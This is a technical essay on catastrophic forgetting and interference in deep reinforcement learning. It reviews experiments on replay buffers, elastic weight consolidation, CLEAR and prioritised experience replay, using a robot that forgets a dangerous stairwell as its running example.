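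In practice, the value estimates in deep Q-learning seldom grow without bound. Van Hasselt and colleagues trained DQN variants with 336 combinations of settings on 57 Atari games, three times each. Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and the discount factor was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100, and they counted any run whose estimates passed that limit as "soft divergence". No run produced unbounded values, but 61% of runs with plain Q-learning diverged softly, often with estimates that rose above a million and later came back down. The share of runs that diverged softly fell from 94% when the target contained one real reward before the bootstrapped estimate to 21% when it contained ten. With double Q-learning and a target network, it was around 10%. Agents with unrealistic values tended to play worse, though some played well with values near 1,000, presumably because their estimates still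 ranked the actions correctly.

This last result matters for failures because the robot walks into the stairwell only if the value of "forward" rises relative to that of "back". An agent can tolerate values that are all inflated together.

### Interference inside a single game

The calculations show that updates can damage distant values, but it takes experiments to find out whether the damage is enough to hold agents back. The best-known is the Memento experiment, from *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games*. Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) trained an agent until its score stopped rising, then trained a copy with separate weights that started every episode where the original had got stuck. Because the weights were separate, nothing the copy learned about the later part of the game could harm the original's skill in the earlier part.

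The original agent was a version of Rainbow, which adds several improvements to DQN, with an extra reward for exploring. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, it stalled at a score of about 6,600. The copy reliably got past that point and reached a maximum of 14,500. So did a second agent that started where the original had stalled but with random weights, so the copy's inherited knowledge didn't explain its progress. The original had also explored past the point where it stalled, and its replay buffer contained experience from there. Fedus and colleagues concluded that it could not learn from that experience without damaging the policy that had got it that far.

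They then repeated the experiment across the whole Atari collection with an ordinary Rainbow agent, starting each copy at the point where a recorded game first reached its highest score. The copies improved on 75% of the games.

| Change to the original agent | Median gain in score |
|---|---|
| Separate copy for the later part of the game (Rainbow) | 25% |
| Separate copy for the later part of the game (DQN) | 17% |
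| Rainbow trained for twice as long | 3.3% |
| Rainbow with double the network capacity, also trained for longer | 7.4% |

The controls rule out training time and network size as the main explanations, but not the copy's starting point. All the copy's episodes begin at the frontier, while the original has to play its way there each time. The original therefore gathers much less experience of the later game, and that experience makes up a smaller share of its buffer. Some of the 25% may come from this difference in data. Training a single network on episodes from both starting points would separate this effect from interference.

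In the second half of the study, Fedus and colleagues tested this more directly. They divided each game into segments by score, trained the network on one segment and measured how the TD errors in all the others changed. They kept the target network fixed, so bootstrapping could not move the targets and any damage came from the shared weights. In Montezuma's Revenge, training on any one of the first five segments reduced the errors in that segment and raised them in the other four. In Pong, training on almost any segment reduced the errors nearly everywhere. Q*bert was similar, except that errors in the opening segment consistently rose. In Breakout the effects were erratic, but training on later segments did more harm to earlier ones than the reverse.

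Pong's result is unsurprising, since the court looks the same at 3–0 as at 10–8, while the rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* look different and require different moves. We can also learn little from it about the Pong player that kept returning to the bottom of the screen, because that area exists at every score. Dividing the game by position instead of score might have given a different result.

### How to measure interference while an agent learns

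The Memento experiment needs a finished agent and a simulator that can restart anywhere. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a measure that works during training. Take a sample of stored transitions, compute the squared TD error of each before and after an update, and average the differences:

$$\text{interference} = \max\left(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left[\delta_i^2(\theta_{t+1}) - \delta_i^2(\theta_t)\right],\; 0\right)$$

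They averaged this over each stretch of training between policy changes, then took the mean of the worst 10% of stretches, because a few bad stretches can ruin an agent even if most are harmless.

To test the interference measure, Liu and colleagues compared it with degradation, the drop from an agent's best earlier performance. They trained 720 agents on two small control tasks, Cart-Pole and Acrobot, the second of which requires swinging up a two-part pendulum. The agents used a DQN variant that holds its policy fixed for 100 to 400 steps at a time, with different buffer and network sizes, and half had target networks. Among agents with target networks, interference and degradation were strongly correlated. Those without were mostly too unstable for the comparison, because they had learned little and so had little performance to lose. Wider networks had more interference and more degradation.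 Batches 10 to 40 times larger did not reliably help, and in two cases made interference worse. Training the network explicitly to keep its errors low after future updates reduced both interference and degradation.

The study is correlational, and Liu and colleagues say they did not carefully control for exploration or for what was in the buffer. *Towards a practical measure of interference for reinforcement learning* (Liu, White and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers and a fourth, reached a different result on target networks. It defined interference as a loss in the policy's actual returns rather than a rise in TD error. On that measure, target networks increased interference in Cart-Pole but reduced it in Two-Rooms, a task where the best route through one room is the opposite of the best route through the other.

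In Two-Rooms, the agent's input includes the room number, so it can always tell the rooms apart. A DQN agent trained for 10,000 steps in the first room and then for 70,000 in the second still did badly when it went back to the first. With one optimiser it never recovered the best policy, and with another it relearned more slowly than an agent starting from scratch. A linear agent with separate features for each room lost none of what it had learned in the first room. The room number did not prevent forgetting in the DQN agent, because its network used the same weights for both rooms.

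An average over stored transitions can hide the forgetting of rare failures. Suppose that a danger state makes up one in a thousand samples and that its value drifts from −10 to 0, while its target stays at −10. Its squared error rises by 100, which adds 0.1 to the average. If the squared errors elsewhere fall by 0.2 on average over the same updates, the overall change is negative and the measure can show no interference. To detect this forgetting, researchers have to sample rare failures deliberately.

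### Networks that generalise too little

Bengio and colleagues found that networks trained by TD learning generalised little between nearby states, rather like lookup tables, although one would expect from the above that they generalise too much. In the Atari games *Ms. Pac-Man*, *Asterix* and *Seaquest*, they measured how an update on one screen changed the error on screens up to 30 steps before and after it. When a network learned by regression towards an expert agent's values, an update also reduced the error on neighbouring screens, especially those within ten steps. With Q-learning, this benefit was less than a tenth as large and faded faster with distance, and with some optimisers the update slightly increased the error there.

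Bengio and colleagues suspect that bootstrapping is the cause. In a stretch of six successive states with no rewards and no discounting, a network might value the states at 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. Each value is then one too low compared with the next, so an update to one state that also raises its neighbours' values helps them. If the values are instead 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 and 2, the errors are the same size but alternate in sign, so an update that raises all the values together makes half of the others worse. A network can reduce such conflicts by treating similar states as unrelated. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, agents did much worse when their gradients overlapped strongly and their errors often changed sign. Reducing reliance on bootstrapping made the gradients of neighbouring screens more alike.

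A second experiment compared classifiers with agents on the same images. The agents saw an 8-by-8-pixel window of each image and could move it before naming what the image showed. Among the classifiers, larger gradient overlaps correlated with a wider gap between performance on training images and on new ones, with a correlation above 0.9. Among agents trained by TD learning, the correlation was weak and in the opposite direction, with smaller overlaps accompanying memorisation.

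If TD networks really were tables, they would not forget failures. Fedus and colleagues measured damage between distant segments of a game, which is compatible with small overlaps between neighbouring screens. A network can fail to apply what it usefully learns on one screen to a nearly identical one and still make its estimates worse in another room.

The findings conflict more sharply on network size. Bengio and colleagues found smaller gradient overlaps in larger networks trained by TD learning, but Liu and colleagues found more interference in wider networks in 2023. Van Hasselt and colleagues saw soft divergence in 67% of plain Q-learning runs with larger networks, against 53% with small ones, though the larger networks still played better. Part of the disagreement comes from using different measures, since an inner product measures how strongly two states are coupled, while a TD error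 measures the resulting harm. The evidence gives no reason to expect a bigger network alone to solve the problem.

### Churn, and attempts to reduce it

This interference appears in behaviour as policy churn, the constant switching of the greedy action. Schaul and colleagues calculate that, at about 10% of states per update, a DQN agent's greedy action in an average state changes a million times during training. They think churn requires both noisy updates and a network in which each update can affect every state. On Catch, a toy game small enough to solve exactly, they moved step by step from a table to something like DQN and found that function approximation was the factor most closely associated with churn.

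Churn can help an agent explore. Agents that always took the greedy action, with no deliberate randomness, still learned well in many Atari games because the greedy action kept changing. When Schaul and colleagues also removed most of the churn, by having the agent act on a slowly updated copy of its network, performance often collapsed. They suggest that churn mostly tries out actions whose values are close to the best. If so, it would spare the robot many falls, but it wouldn't provide new evidence about the stairs until the estimated value of going forward had already drifted close to that of the best action.

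*Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* describes how churn compounds in agents that learn both values and a policy. An update changes values outside the batch, those changes push the policy in a slightly wrong direction, and the changed policy alters the targets for the next update. To limit this, Tang and Berseth draw a second batch from the replay buffer at each update and penalise any change in the network's outputs on that batch since the previous step. The penalty reduced churn and improved scores on a set of miniature Atari games. The benefit was clearest in wide networks. On a simulated four-legged walker, PPO with a network four times the usual width averaged 3,014 without the penalty and 4,917 with it. Penalising changes in the values helped two other algorithms, TD3 and SAC, only slightly.

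*The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) describes this method as suppressing the off-diagonal entries of $K$, which link different states. Taken far enough, this makes the network act like a lookup table, and the robot would have to learn the danger of each stairwell separately, by falling down it. The second batch also comes from the replay buffer, so the method protects what the network learned from a failure only while the buffer still holds that failure and only when the batch includes it.

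*Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026) replaces the Q-network with an exact formula based on the kernel $K$. Even with this formula, the experimenters had to freeze the replay buffer during each round of training to keep learning stable.

### What counts as forgetting

All these measures detect changes such as a larger TD error, a lower score or a different greedy action, but none of them distinguishes lost knowledge from a justified update. If someone bricks up the stairwell, a robot that raises its value for "forward at B" has learned correctly, even though the error on its old stair transitions will be larger.

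*Forgetting Is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proposes a definition meant to separate the two. A learner generates answers from its own current predictions and is then trained on them. These answers add no new information, so its predictions should stay the same on average. If they shift, the update rule has lost information. The size of the shift after $k$ such updates is the learner's "propensity to forget".

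Sanati and colleagues prove that exact Bayesian learning, which tracks every hypothesis still compatible with the data, never forgets in this sense, even when its model of the world is wrong. In the corridor example, a Bayesian learner given noise-free values of −10 for the danger state and 12.5 for the corridor would arrive at weights of 12.5 and −33.3, whichever value it received first. Gradient descent reaches those weights only if it keeps training on both values. A learner can therefore change its weights without forgetting, although many methods for preventing forgetting work by limiting such changes.

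The neural networks in their experiments all forgot to some degree, even when the data distribution never changed. In a DQN agent learning Cart-Pole, forgetting rose and fell with the TD loss. Both were low at first, rose while the agent was taking in new information, then fell again. In their regression tests, the networks that forgot least were not the ones that learned fastest. A network that can't retain everything seems to need to forget some things to learn quickly, and an agent should discard early values that are outdated.

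The agent should retain what it learned from falling down the stairs throughout this process, but the definition doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice if that knowledge is lost. A Q-network predicts values but doesn't generate its own input states, so the tester has to supply them. If the tester takes them from the agent's recent experience, few, if any, will be from the stairwell.

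## Does keeping old experience prevent the forgetting?

A robot that no longer goes near the stairwell can still train on transitions from there if its replay buffer keeps them and it draws them often enough. Each one it draws can correct its value for "forward at B" without another fall. *Experience Selection in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Control* (De Bruin, Kober and colleagues, 2018) treats keeping and drawing transitions as separate decisions. An agent can choose which to draw based on what it can learn from now, but the choice of which to keep depends on what it will need later, because it cannot recover experience it has discarded. If it draws uniformly at random, as DQN does, the rule for keeping transitions determines how often it rehearses a failure.

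### Twenty transitions from the stairwell

Suppose the robot records 20 danger transitions in its first million steps and then avoids the stairs. It updates once per step on a batch of 32 transitions. While the buffer holds exactly those million transitions, a batch contains $32 \times 20 / 1{,}000{,}000 = 0.00064$ danger transitions on average, so the robot draws one about every 1,560 updates.

What happens to the 20 depends on which transitions the robot keeps. DQN keeps only the newest, and *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (2020) notes that later agents have often kept its capacity of one million. After a million further steps, a buffer of that size holds none of the 20. A robot that keeps everything never loses them, but they make up a shrinking share of its data. After 100 million steps, it draws one of them about once every 156,000 updates.

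Reservoir sampling keeps a uniform random sample of the whole past in a fixed space. Isele and Cosgun (2018), in *Selective Experience Replay for Lifelong Learning*, implement it by giving each transition a random number when it arrives and keeping those with the highest numbers. After $t$ steps, every transition has the same chance of being in a buffer of size $|B|$, however old it is:

$$p = \min\left(1, \frac{|B|}{t}\right)$$

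If the reservoir has a million places and the robot has taken 100 million steps, each transition has a 1% chance of still being stored. On average, 0.2 of the 20 danger transitions remain, and there is an 82% chance that none do. A reservoir needs far less memory than a complete record, but on average the robot draws danger transitions from it just as rarely.

The remaining option is to reserve places for chosen events and never overwrite them. Twenty places in a million would leave almost all of the memory free for other experience, but someone has to decide in advance which events to protect.

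| What the buffer keeps | Danger transitions left after 100 million steps | Updates per danger transition drawn |
|---|---|---|
| The newest million | 0 | Never draws one |
| Everything | 20 | 156,000 |
| A random million from the whole past | 0.2 on average | 156,000 on average |
| The newest million, with 20 places reserved | 20 | 1,560 |

Even the last row may not be enough. In the earlier example with two weights, seven updates in the corridor erased about half of the danger state's value, and closing half of the resulting gap took 19 samples. Drawing 19 samples takes about 30,000 updates at a rate of one every 1,560, and about three million at one every 156,000. A real network could do better, because it may generalise from one stair transition to the others, but a stored transition can clearly have very little effect.

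### Small memories before DQN

Researchers used stored experience to reduce interference a decade before DQN. In *Reinforcement Learning Using Feedforward Neural Network with Memory Mechanism*, Ozawa and Shiraga (2003) warned that interference could be serious in reinforcement learning because rewards arrive one at a time. They added a small memory to the network and tested it on tasks whose range of states grew during learning. The network learned accurate values with much less memory than conventional approaches.

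*A Memory-Based Reinforcement Learning Model Utilizing Macro-Actions* (Murata and Ozawa, 2005) built on this design. Its memory held a few representative inputs and the network's outputs for them, and the network retrained on some of these pairs along with each new sample. In Mountain-Car, where a car has to get up a steep hill, the memory cut the average number of steps to the goal from 327 to 245 over the last 50 of 200 episodes. It made almost no difference in six grid worlds. The agent needed one fewer episode with the memory in one of them and the same number in the other five. The paper's larger gains came from its main subject, macro-actions, useful sequences of actions that the agent learns to repeat.

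This kind of memory stores the network's answers, whereas DQN's buffer stores the events. A stored answer of −19 for "forward at B" involves no bootstrapping, so it cannot drift when values elsewhere change, but it also keeps any error it had when the agent saved it. With a stored event, the agent computes a new target each time it replays the event, which can correct an old error or introduce a new one.

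### What a buffer should contain

In *The importance of experience replay database composition in deep reinforcement learning*, De Bruin and colleagues (2015) traced the robot's problem to the contents of the replay buffer. When an agent succeeds consistently, a small buffer that keeps only the newest transitions fills with near-identical ones, and the lack of errors in the data can make learning diverge. In *Improved deep reinforcement learning for robotics through distribution-based experience retention* (2016), the same group suggested spreading the stored transitions roughly evenly over the states the agent has visited.

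Isele and Cosgun compared four rules for a long-term memory, which they kept alongside a small newest-only buffer so that the network also trained on everything new. The rules were:

- surprise, which keeps the transitions with the largest TD errors
- reward, which keeps those with the largest returns, positive or negative
- distribution matching, which is reservoir sampling
- coverage, which discards transitions that have the most stored neighbours within a fixed distance

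The agent drove a simulated car and had to decide when to go and when to wait at a junction. It learned five kinds of junction in turn, with 10,000 training experiences on each. It forgot earlier junctions when it stored only its newest 1,000 experiences, but not when it stored all of them. Choosing which experiences to keep by distribution matching or by coverage also prevented the forgetting, and worked nearly as well as unlimited storage. Choosing them by surprise or by reward did not prevent it.

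Selecting experiences by surprise worked poorly, although it seems a natural way to preserve failures. Isele and Cosgun suggest that a large TD error marks something the network has not learned, whereas a memory should protect what it has learned. In the stairwell example, the TD error on a stored fall shrinks as the robot learns from it, and under this rule the robot then discards the fall. Keeping the experiences with the smallest errors didn't work well either. The result for reward is weaker evidence about catastrophes, because the experiment tested whether the car remembered how to handle whole junctions, which a few extreme events could not have taught it.

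Coverage did better than distribution matching when the agent had spent little time on a task. The car trained on a right turn for 2,000 steps and then on a six-lane crossing for 25,000. Under distribution matching, right-turn experience was expected to fill about 7% of the long-term memory. Coverage kept more of that experience, and the car stayed better at right turns. Isele and Cosgun note that coverage favours outliers and rare events, which may include failures that other rules would miss.

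For the robot, this depends on how the rule measures distance. Coverage performed worse than usual when Isele and Cosgun tried it on images of handwritten digits, probably because they had no good way to measure distance between images. The danger states most exposed to interference are those that look much like a stretch of corridor, and the rule may discard them because it counts hundreds of corridor transitions as their neighbours.

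No rule for choosing which experiences to keep and replay has worked best on every task. De Bruin and colleagues began their 2018 study with two control tasks that look closely related. A large buffer sampled by TD error clearly beat uniform sampling from recent episodes on one task and clearly did worse on the other. Zhang and Sutton (2017), in *A Deeper Look at Experience Replay*, found that a buffer that is too small or too large can badly hurt learning, and that the complexity of agents had masked this sensitivity.

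### CLEAR: replaying events and old answers together

*Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues, 2018) describes CLEAR, a method that combines stored events with stored answers. The agent learns a policy $\pi$ and a state value $V$, normally from an equal mix of new and replayed experience. The answers stored with each step are the action probabilities $\mu$ and the value estimate $V_{\text{replay}}$ that the network produced at the time.

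Replayed actions come from older policies, so CLEAR scales each TD error by how likely the present policy is to take the same action:

$$\rho_t = \min\left(\bar\rho,\ \frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\mu(a_t|s_t)}\right), \qquad \delta_t = \rho_t\left(r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\right)$$

The constant $\bar\rho$ caps the ratio. The agent sums these errors over several steps to get a value target $v_t$, then trains on three ordinary losses. One is the squared gap between $V(s_t)$ and $v_t$. Another is the policy loss, $-\rho_t \log \pi(a_t|s_t)\,(r_t + \gamma v_{t+1} - V(s_t))$, which makes an action more probable if it turned out better than expected and less probable if it turned out worse. The third discourages the policy from becoming too certain. On replayed steps only, CLEAR adds two cloning losses, which penalise the network for departing from its own past outputs:

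$$L_{\text{policy}} = \sum_a \mu(a|s)\log\frac{\mu(a|s)}{\pi(a|s)}, \qquad L_{\text{value}} = \left(V(s) - V_{\text{replay}}(s)\right)^2$$

Rolnick and colleagues trained agents on three tasks in DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional game worlds, and switched between the tasks in a repeating cycle. The scores are averages over all of training, so they include any periods of forgetting.

| Training | Exploring for objects | Collecting in rooms | Keys and doors |
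|---|---|---|---|
| A separate network for each task | 29.24 | 8.79 | 19.91 |
| One network, all tasks at once | 32.35 | 8.81 | 20.56 |
| One network, tasks in turn, no replay | 17.99 | 5.01 | 10.87 |
| CLEAR | 31.40 | 8.00 | 18.13 |
| CLEAR without the cloning losses | 28.66 | 7.79 | 16.63 |
| CLEAR on replayed data only | 31.09 | 7.48 | 13.39 |

A single network trained on all three tasks at once did as well as separate networks, so it could hold all three skills. It scored about 40% lower when it trained on the tasks in turn, and CLEAR recovered most of that loss. Replaying stored events without cloning accounted for roughly 80% or more of the improvement on each task.

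Rolnick and colleagues also tested dilution, the shrinking share of any one task in a growing buffer. They inserted a fourth task at different points in the sequence. An agent that trained only on replayed data learned this task less well the later it appeared, because the task then made up less of the buffer. When half the training data were new, the timing made no difference. New data therefore solve the dilution problem for the agent's current task, but not for the stairs, where a careful robot gets no new data.

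The method worked even with fairly small buffers. In training on 900 million frames, buffers of 450 million and 50 million frames worked about equally well. A buffer of 5 million, which held about one frame in 200, led to some forgetting, possibly because the network overfitted to the few examples it had.

CLEAR would weight a recorded fall by how likely the robot is to repeat the action that led to it. Suppose the robot was stepping forward at B with probability 0.5 when it fell, and now does so with probability 0.001. The ratio $\rho$ of the new probability to the old is 0.002, so the recorded fall has almost no effect on training. If the probability drifts up to 0.25, the ratio rises to 0.5 and the fall counts again. This suits a rare failure well because the correction grows as the robot becomes more likely to repeat the mistake, provided that the buffer still holds the fall and the agent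 draws it in time.

The cloning losses work against this. They pull the network towards the outputs it gave when the experience was recorded, and at the time of the fall it had a poor policy and predicted no harm. Rolnick and colleagues expect this kind of problem to fade as better policies produce a growing part of the buffer. That is true of the corridor, but a robot that now avoids the stairs has few recordings of itself behaving well there. The harm may be slight, since the policy-cloning loss has only a hundredth of the weight of the main policy loss. The experiments measured scores on whole tasks, so they do not show how large the harm is.

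### How long a buffer preserves a skill

In the parking experiments in *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the SAC agent's replay buffer kept only the newest million transitions. The agent retained its skill at perpendicular parking, the first task, until about step 1.25 million. Transitions from that task made up half of the buffer when it filled at step 1 million and a quarter at step 1.25 million, and the last of them left at step 1.5 million. The skill therefore began to fade while the buffer still held about 250,000 relevant transitions.

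When the experimenters mixed the four tasks at random throughout training, all the agents did about as well as agents trained on one task. As in the DeepMind Lab experiment, the networks had enough capacity to learn every task, and they forgot tasks because they stopped receiving data on them.

In these experiments, however, each skill made up a large share of the replay data. Performance on perpendicular parking began to suffer when its share of the buffer fell to a quarter, and each of CLEAR's three tasks supplied about a third of the data. The robot's 20 danger transitions make up 0.002% of a million. Avoiding one step at one place may take far less data than parking a car, so the percentages are not directly comparable. Even so, replay's success at preserving whole skills is weak evidence that uniform replay can keep an agent from forgetting a handful of failures.

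### Protecting the weights instead

The main alternative needs no stored experience. Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, estimates how much each weight mattered to an earlier task and then penalises changes to the important ones:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2}F_i\left(\theta_i - \theta_i^*\right)^2$$

Here $\theta_i^*$ is the value of weight $i$ at the end of the earlier task, $F_i$ is the weight's estimated importance, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the protection. The estimate comes from the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the policy's action probabilities are to each weight.

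The parking researchers tried EWC with PPO, which learns only from its current policy's data and so does not combine easily with a replay buffer. They measured how much performance on each earlier task changed between the end of training on that task and the end of the whole sequence. Without EWC, the average change was −0.904, on a scale where −1 means going from complete success to complete failure. The best of five EWC settings improved this to −0.764, so the agent still lost most of what it had learned. Stronger protection also tended to make new tasks harder to learn.

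Rolnick and colleagues compared EWC with CLEAR on six Atari games that the agent played in turn. CLEAR had the higher average score over training in five games, and EWC did worse than plain training in four. The plain agent forgot heavily but relearned each game quickly, and quick relearning raises an average taken over training. A robot that forgot about stairs could therefore score well on this measure if it relearned quickly, even if it had to fall down them to do so.

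EWC has two further problems with avoided failures. It requires a clear boundary between tasks, but the robot grows cautious gradually. It also estimates each weight's importance from a sample of the agent's experience, often taken at the end of a task, when a skilled robot has stopped visiting the stairs. EWC will then rate a weight that matters only on the stairs as unimportant and leave it free to change.

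### Replay and safety limits in the same agent

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) tested replay and EWC on robots that also had to obey a safety limit. In the simplest environment, a simulated two-legged "cheetah" earned reward for running but incurred a cost whenever it exceeded a set speed. Every million steps, the experimenters removed or restored one of its legs. They measured forgetting as the drop in reward between leaving a condition and returning to it, relative to the reward the agent had gained there.

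| Method | Final reward | Forgetting | Total safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.242 | 7,368 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.242 | 6,423 |
| PPO with replay | 505 | 0.173 | 667 |
| PPO with EWC and a penalty for safety costs | 1,631 | 0.180 | 393 |

Replay reduced forgetting the most, but the reward fell by three quarters. The low safety cost doesn't show that replay made the agent safer, because a cheetah that barely runs seldom exceeds the speed limit. EWC alone made no difference to forgetting here, though it reduced it somewhat in the other two environments. EWC with a safety penalty reduced forgetting about as much as replay did, with three times replay's reward.

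The result is a reason for caution about adding a replay buffer to PPO, but it is much weaker evidence about replay in general. Half the data in each update came from a buffer of 5 million past experiences generated by older policies, whereas PPO is designed for data from the current policy. CLEAR was designed to handle this mismatch. Coursey and colleagues used its half-and-half mixture of old and new experience, but left out its cloning losses and replaced its off-policy algorithm with PPO. They also reused PPO's settings without tuning them for replay. They recommend that future work combine replay with off-policy algorithms.

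A Q-learner has less trouble with old data. If a recorded step forward at B ended in a fall, the target is −100 whichever policy took the step. The record would become wrong if the environment changed, for example if the stairwell were bricked up.

Coursey and colleagues could not test replay in the two larger environments because the computer ran out of memory. One environment had a four-legged robot whose state consists of 105 numbers. By a rough calculation, 5 million transitions from this environment take up 4 to 9 gigabytes, and the machine had 256 gigabytes, so the failure may be due as much to the implementation as to replay itself.

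The other large environment was a robot arm that had to close a tap, push a button and shut a drawer without tipping over a mug of coffee. CPO, a method that limits the expected safety cost at each policy update, tipped the mug much more often when the task changed from the tap to the button, even though the rule about the mug stayed the same. The first spike could be due to the unfamiliar task, but a second spike, when the arm returned to the button task, is better evidence that it had forgotten. EWC with the safety penalty avoided the spikes but completed only 14% of its tasks, against 85% for CPO. Replay was not tested in this environment, so we don't know whether rehearsing old collisions with the mug would have prevented new ones. Coursey and colleagues suggest using replay buffers to rehearse safety-critical states.

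### Fitting more of the past into less memory

Memory limits matter for agents that learn from images. A million Atari screens of 84 by 84 pixels take up about 7 gigabytes at one byte per pixel, so a complete record of 100 million steps would need about 700 gigabytes. *Map-based Experience Replay* (2023) describes a method by Li and colleagues that saves space by storing only the first state of each episode and the actions and rewards that followed, then reconstructing the later states with a learned model of the environment. Other researchers have trained a generative model to produce imitations of old experience. According to the parking researchers, this seems to work only for small numbers of tasks, because the model's capacity is limited.

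The accuracy of a reconstruction depends on the model that produces it. If that model is a neural network trained mostly on the corridor, it can forget the stairs in the same way as the value network, and it will then reconstruct an old fall as something less alarming.

*Endpoint Replay* (Panahi, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026) stores real transitions but fewer of them. Simply thinning out the buffer can leave a transition from A to B but none that starts at B. The target for A then contains a value for B that no update corrects. Panahi and colleagues call such a target unanchored. They took 1,000 transitions from a trained agent in Pinball, a game of steering a ball around obstacles, and kept every tenth one. A network that continued training on these isolated transitions diverged.

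Reservoir sampling has the same flaw. When Panahi and colleagues replaced a good agent's buffer of 10,000 with one of 1,000, most of it a reservoir, the agent played worse and the errors in its targets grew. The flaw does not always do damage, since Isele and Cosgun's reservoirs worked well with isolated transitions. It may matter less when the buffer holds plenty of similar states. CLEAR largely avoids it by keeping or discarding whole stretches of consecutive steps. A recorded fall can safely be stored alone because its target is just the reward, but the steps leading up to it need other steps stored with them.

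Endpoint Replay merges each run of ten steps into one stored transition, which contains the first state and action, the discounted sum of the ten rewards, and the final state and action. The next stored transition starts from that final state and action, so every value that appears in a target is also updated. In each batch of 32 transitions, 28 come from a small buffer of only the newest transitions and four are merged transitions.

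On 12 Atari games, Endpoint Replay with a tenth of the usual storage beat a standard million-transition buffer in six, tied in one and did slightly worse in five. With a fiftieth of the storage, it matched or beat the standard buffer in five. It also beat reservoir sampling at both sizes.

Endpoint Replay compresses DQN's newest-only buffer but doesn't make it go back any further. With a tenth of the storage it goes back about 910,000 steps, and with a fiftieth about 110,000, so the robot's 20 danger transitions would still be gone within a million steps. A full-sized buffer with the same compression could go back ten million steps, but Panahi and colleagues did not test this. Merging would also make the record of a fall less precise, because unless a run happened to start at B, the −100 would count against an earlier action, perhaps one the robot took well away from the stairs.

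A more serious problem is that the method can understate the risk of bad outcomes. Older policies were usually worse, so ten-step rewards recorded under them tend to underestimate what the agent can now achieve. To offset this, Panahi and colleagues replace the average with an expectile, which gives more weight to outcomes above the estimate than below it. A parameter $\tau$ sets the balance, and 0.5 gives the ordinary average. Suppose one run in ten from some state ends in a fall worth −100 and the others are worth 0. The average is −10, but with $\tau = 0.9$ the expectile is about −1.2.

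The estimate of −1.2 is closer to the truth if the robot fell because it used to be clumsy, since it can now choose one of the safe runs. But if the floor is slippery and one run in ten ends in a fall whatever the robot does, the true value is −10 and the estimate leaves out most of the danger. Panahi and colleagues prove that their method converges to the best policy in deterministic environments, and advise against using it where outcomes depend heavily on chance.

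## What does prioritised replay do to the values an agent learns?

With 20 danger transitions in a buffer of a million, a robot that samples uniformly draws one of them about every 1,560 updates. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) proposed replaying transitions with larger TD errors more often, so that the agent's own errors guide the sampling and nobody has to label the failures. The method became a standard part of DQN's successors, including Rainbow. But it can also change the values an agent converges to, and the change can be large for rare failures.

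### How the agent chooses what to replay

Each stored transition $i$ has a priority $p_i = |\delta_i| + \epsilon$. Here $\delta_i$ is its TD error when the agent last replayed it, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that gives even a perfectly predicted transition some chance. The agent draws transition $i$ with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ sets how strongly sampling favours transitions with larger errors, from uniform sampling at 0 to sampling in proportion to the error at 1. A new transition has no known error, so the agent gives it the highest priority seen so far, which makes an early replay likely. After each batch, the agent updates only the priorities of the transitions in that batch.

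Suppose the robot's TD errors are about 10 on the danger transitions and 0.1 on everything else. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the value Schaul and colleagues used for this version of the method, each danger transition is $100^{0.6} \approx 16$ times as likely to be drawn as an ordinary one. The robot then draws a danger transition about every 100 updates instead of every 1,560.

Transitions that the agent draws more often also have more influence on its values. To correct for this, the agent multiplies each update by an importance weight:

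$$w_i = \left(\frac{1}{N\,P(i)}\right)^{\beta}$$

where $N$ is the number of stored transitions. With $\beta = 1$ the correction is complete, so a transition that the agent draws 16 times as often gets updates a sixteenth of the size. Schaul and colleagues started $\beta$ at 0.4 and raised it to 1 over the course of training. They reasoned that the bias matters most near the end, since everything else is changing before then anyway.

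Drawing a transition 16 times as often and shrinking its updates by the same factor replaces one large step with 16 small ones. This is safer because a gradient is reliable only close to the current weights. In a related result, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2020) proved in *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay* that, among all combinations of sampling and loss that give the same average update, the least noisy one makes every step the same size and does all the weighting through sampling.

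### A blind cliff walk and 57 Atari games

Schaul and colleagues built a game called Blind Cliffwalk to show what a good replay order can achieve. The player goes through $n$ states in a row and has to choose the right one of two actions in each. A wrong action ends the episode with no reward, and the right action in the last state earns a reward of 1. The right action alternates from state to state, so a player can't generalise from one to the next.

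Prioritized Experience Replay reports an experiment in which the buffer was filled by trying every possible sequence of actions. With 16 states, that gives 131,070 transitions, exactly one of which contains the reward. A learner that samples uniformly needs 131,070 draws on average to find that transition once, and the value then has to spread back through the other states. Replaying the transition with the largest error cut the number of updates needed to learn the values by orders of magnitude.

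In this game, successes are rare and failures are common. The buffer never changes, and outcomes are deterministic. The experiment shows that prioritised replay can help an agent learn quickly from a rare record, but it doesn't show that the agent retains what it learned.

A side experiment with handwritten digits is closer to the robot's problem. Schaul and colleagues removed 99% of the training examples of the digits 0 to 4 and tested on all ten digits equally. Prioritised sampling, which used no information about the imbalance, performed nearly as well as a network trained with the rare digits weighted 100 times as heavily. They had expected this because errors on rare classes shrink more slowly, which keeps their priorities high.

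Prioritised replay became well known through its results on Atari games. Adding it to DQN raised the median score over 49 games from 48% to 106% of the human level, with higher scores in 41 of them. Adding it to the stronger Double DQN raised the median over 57 games from 111% to 128% and roughly halved the training needed to match the original agent. These scores came from a single training run per game. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are very hard to find, the agent scored about 0% with or without prioritised replay, because a sampling rule can only replay experiences the agent has already recorded.

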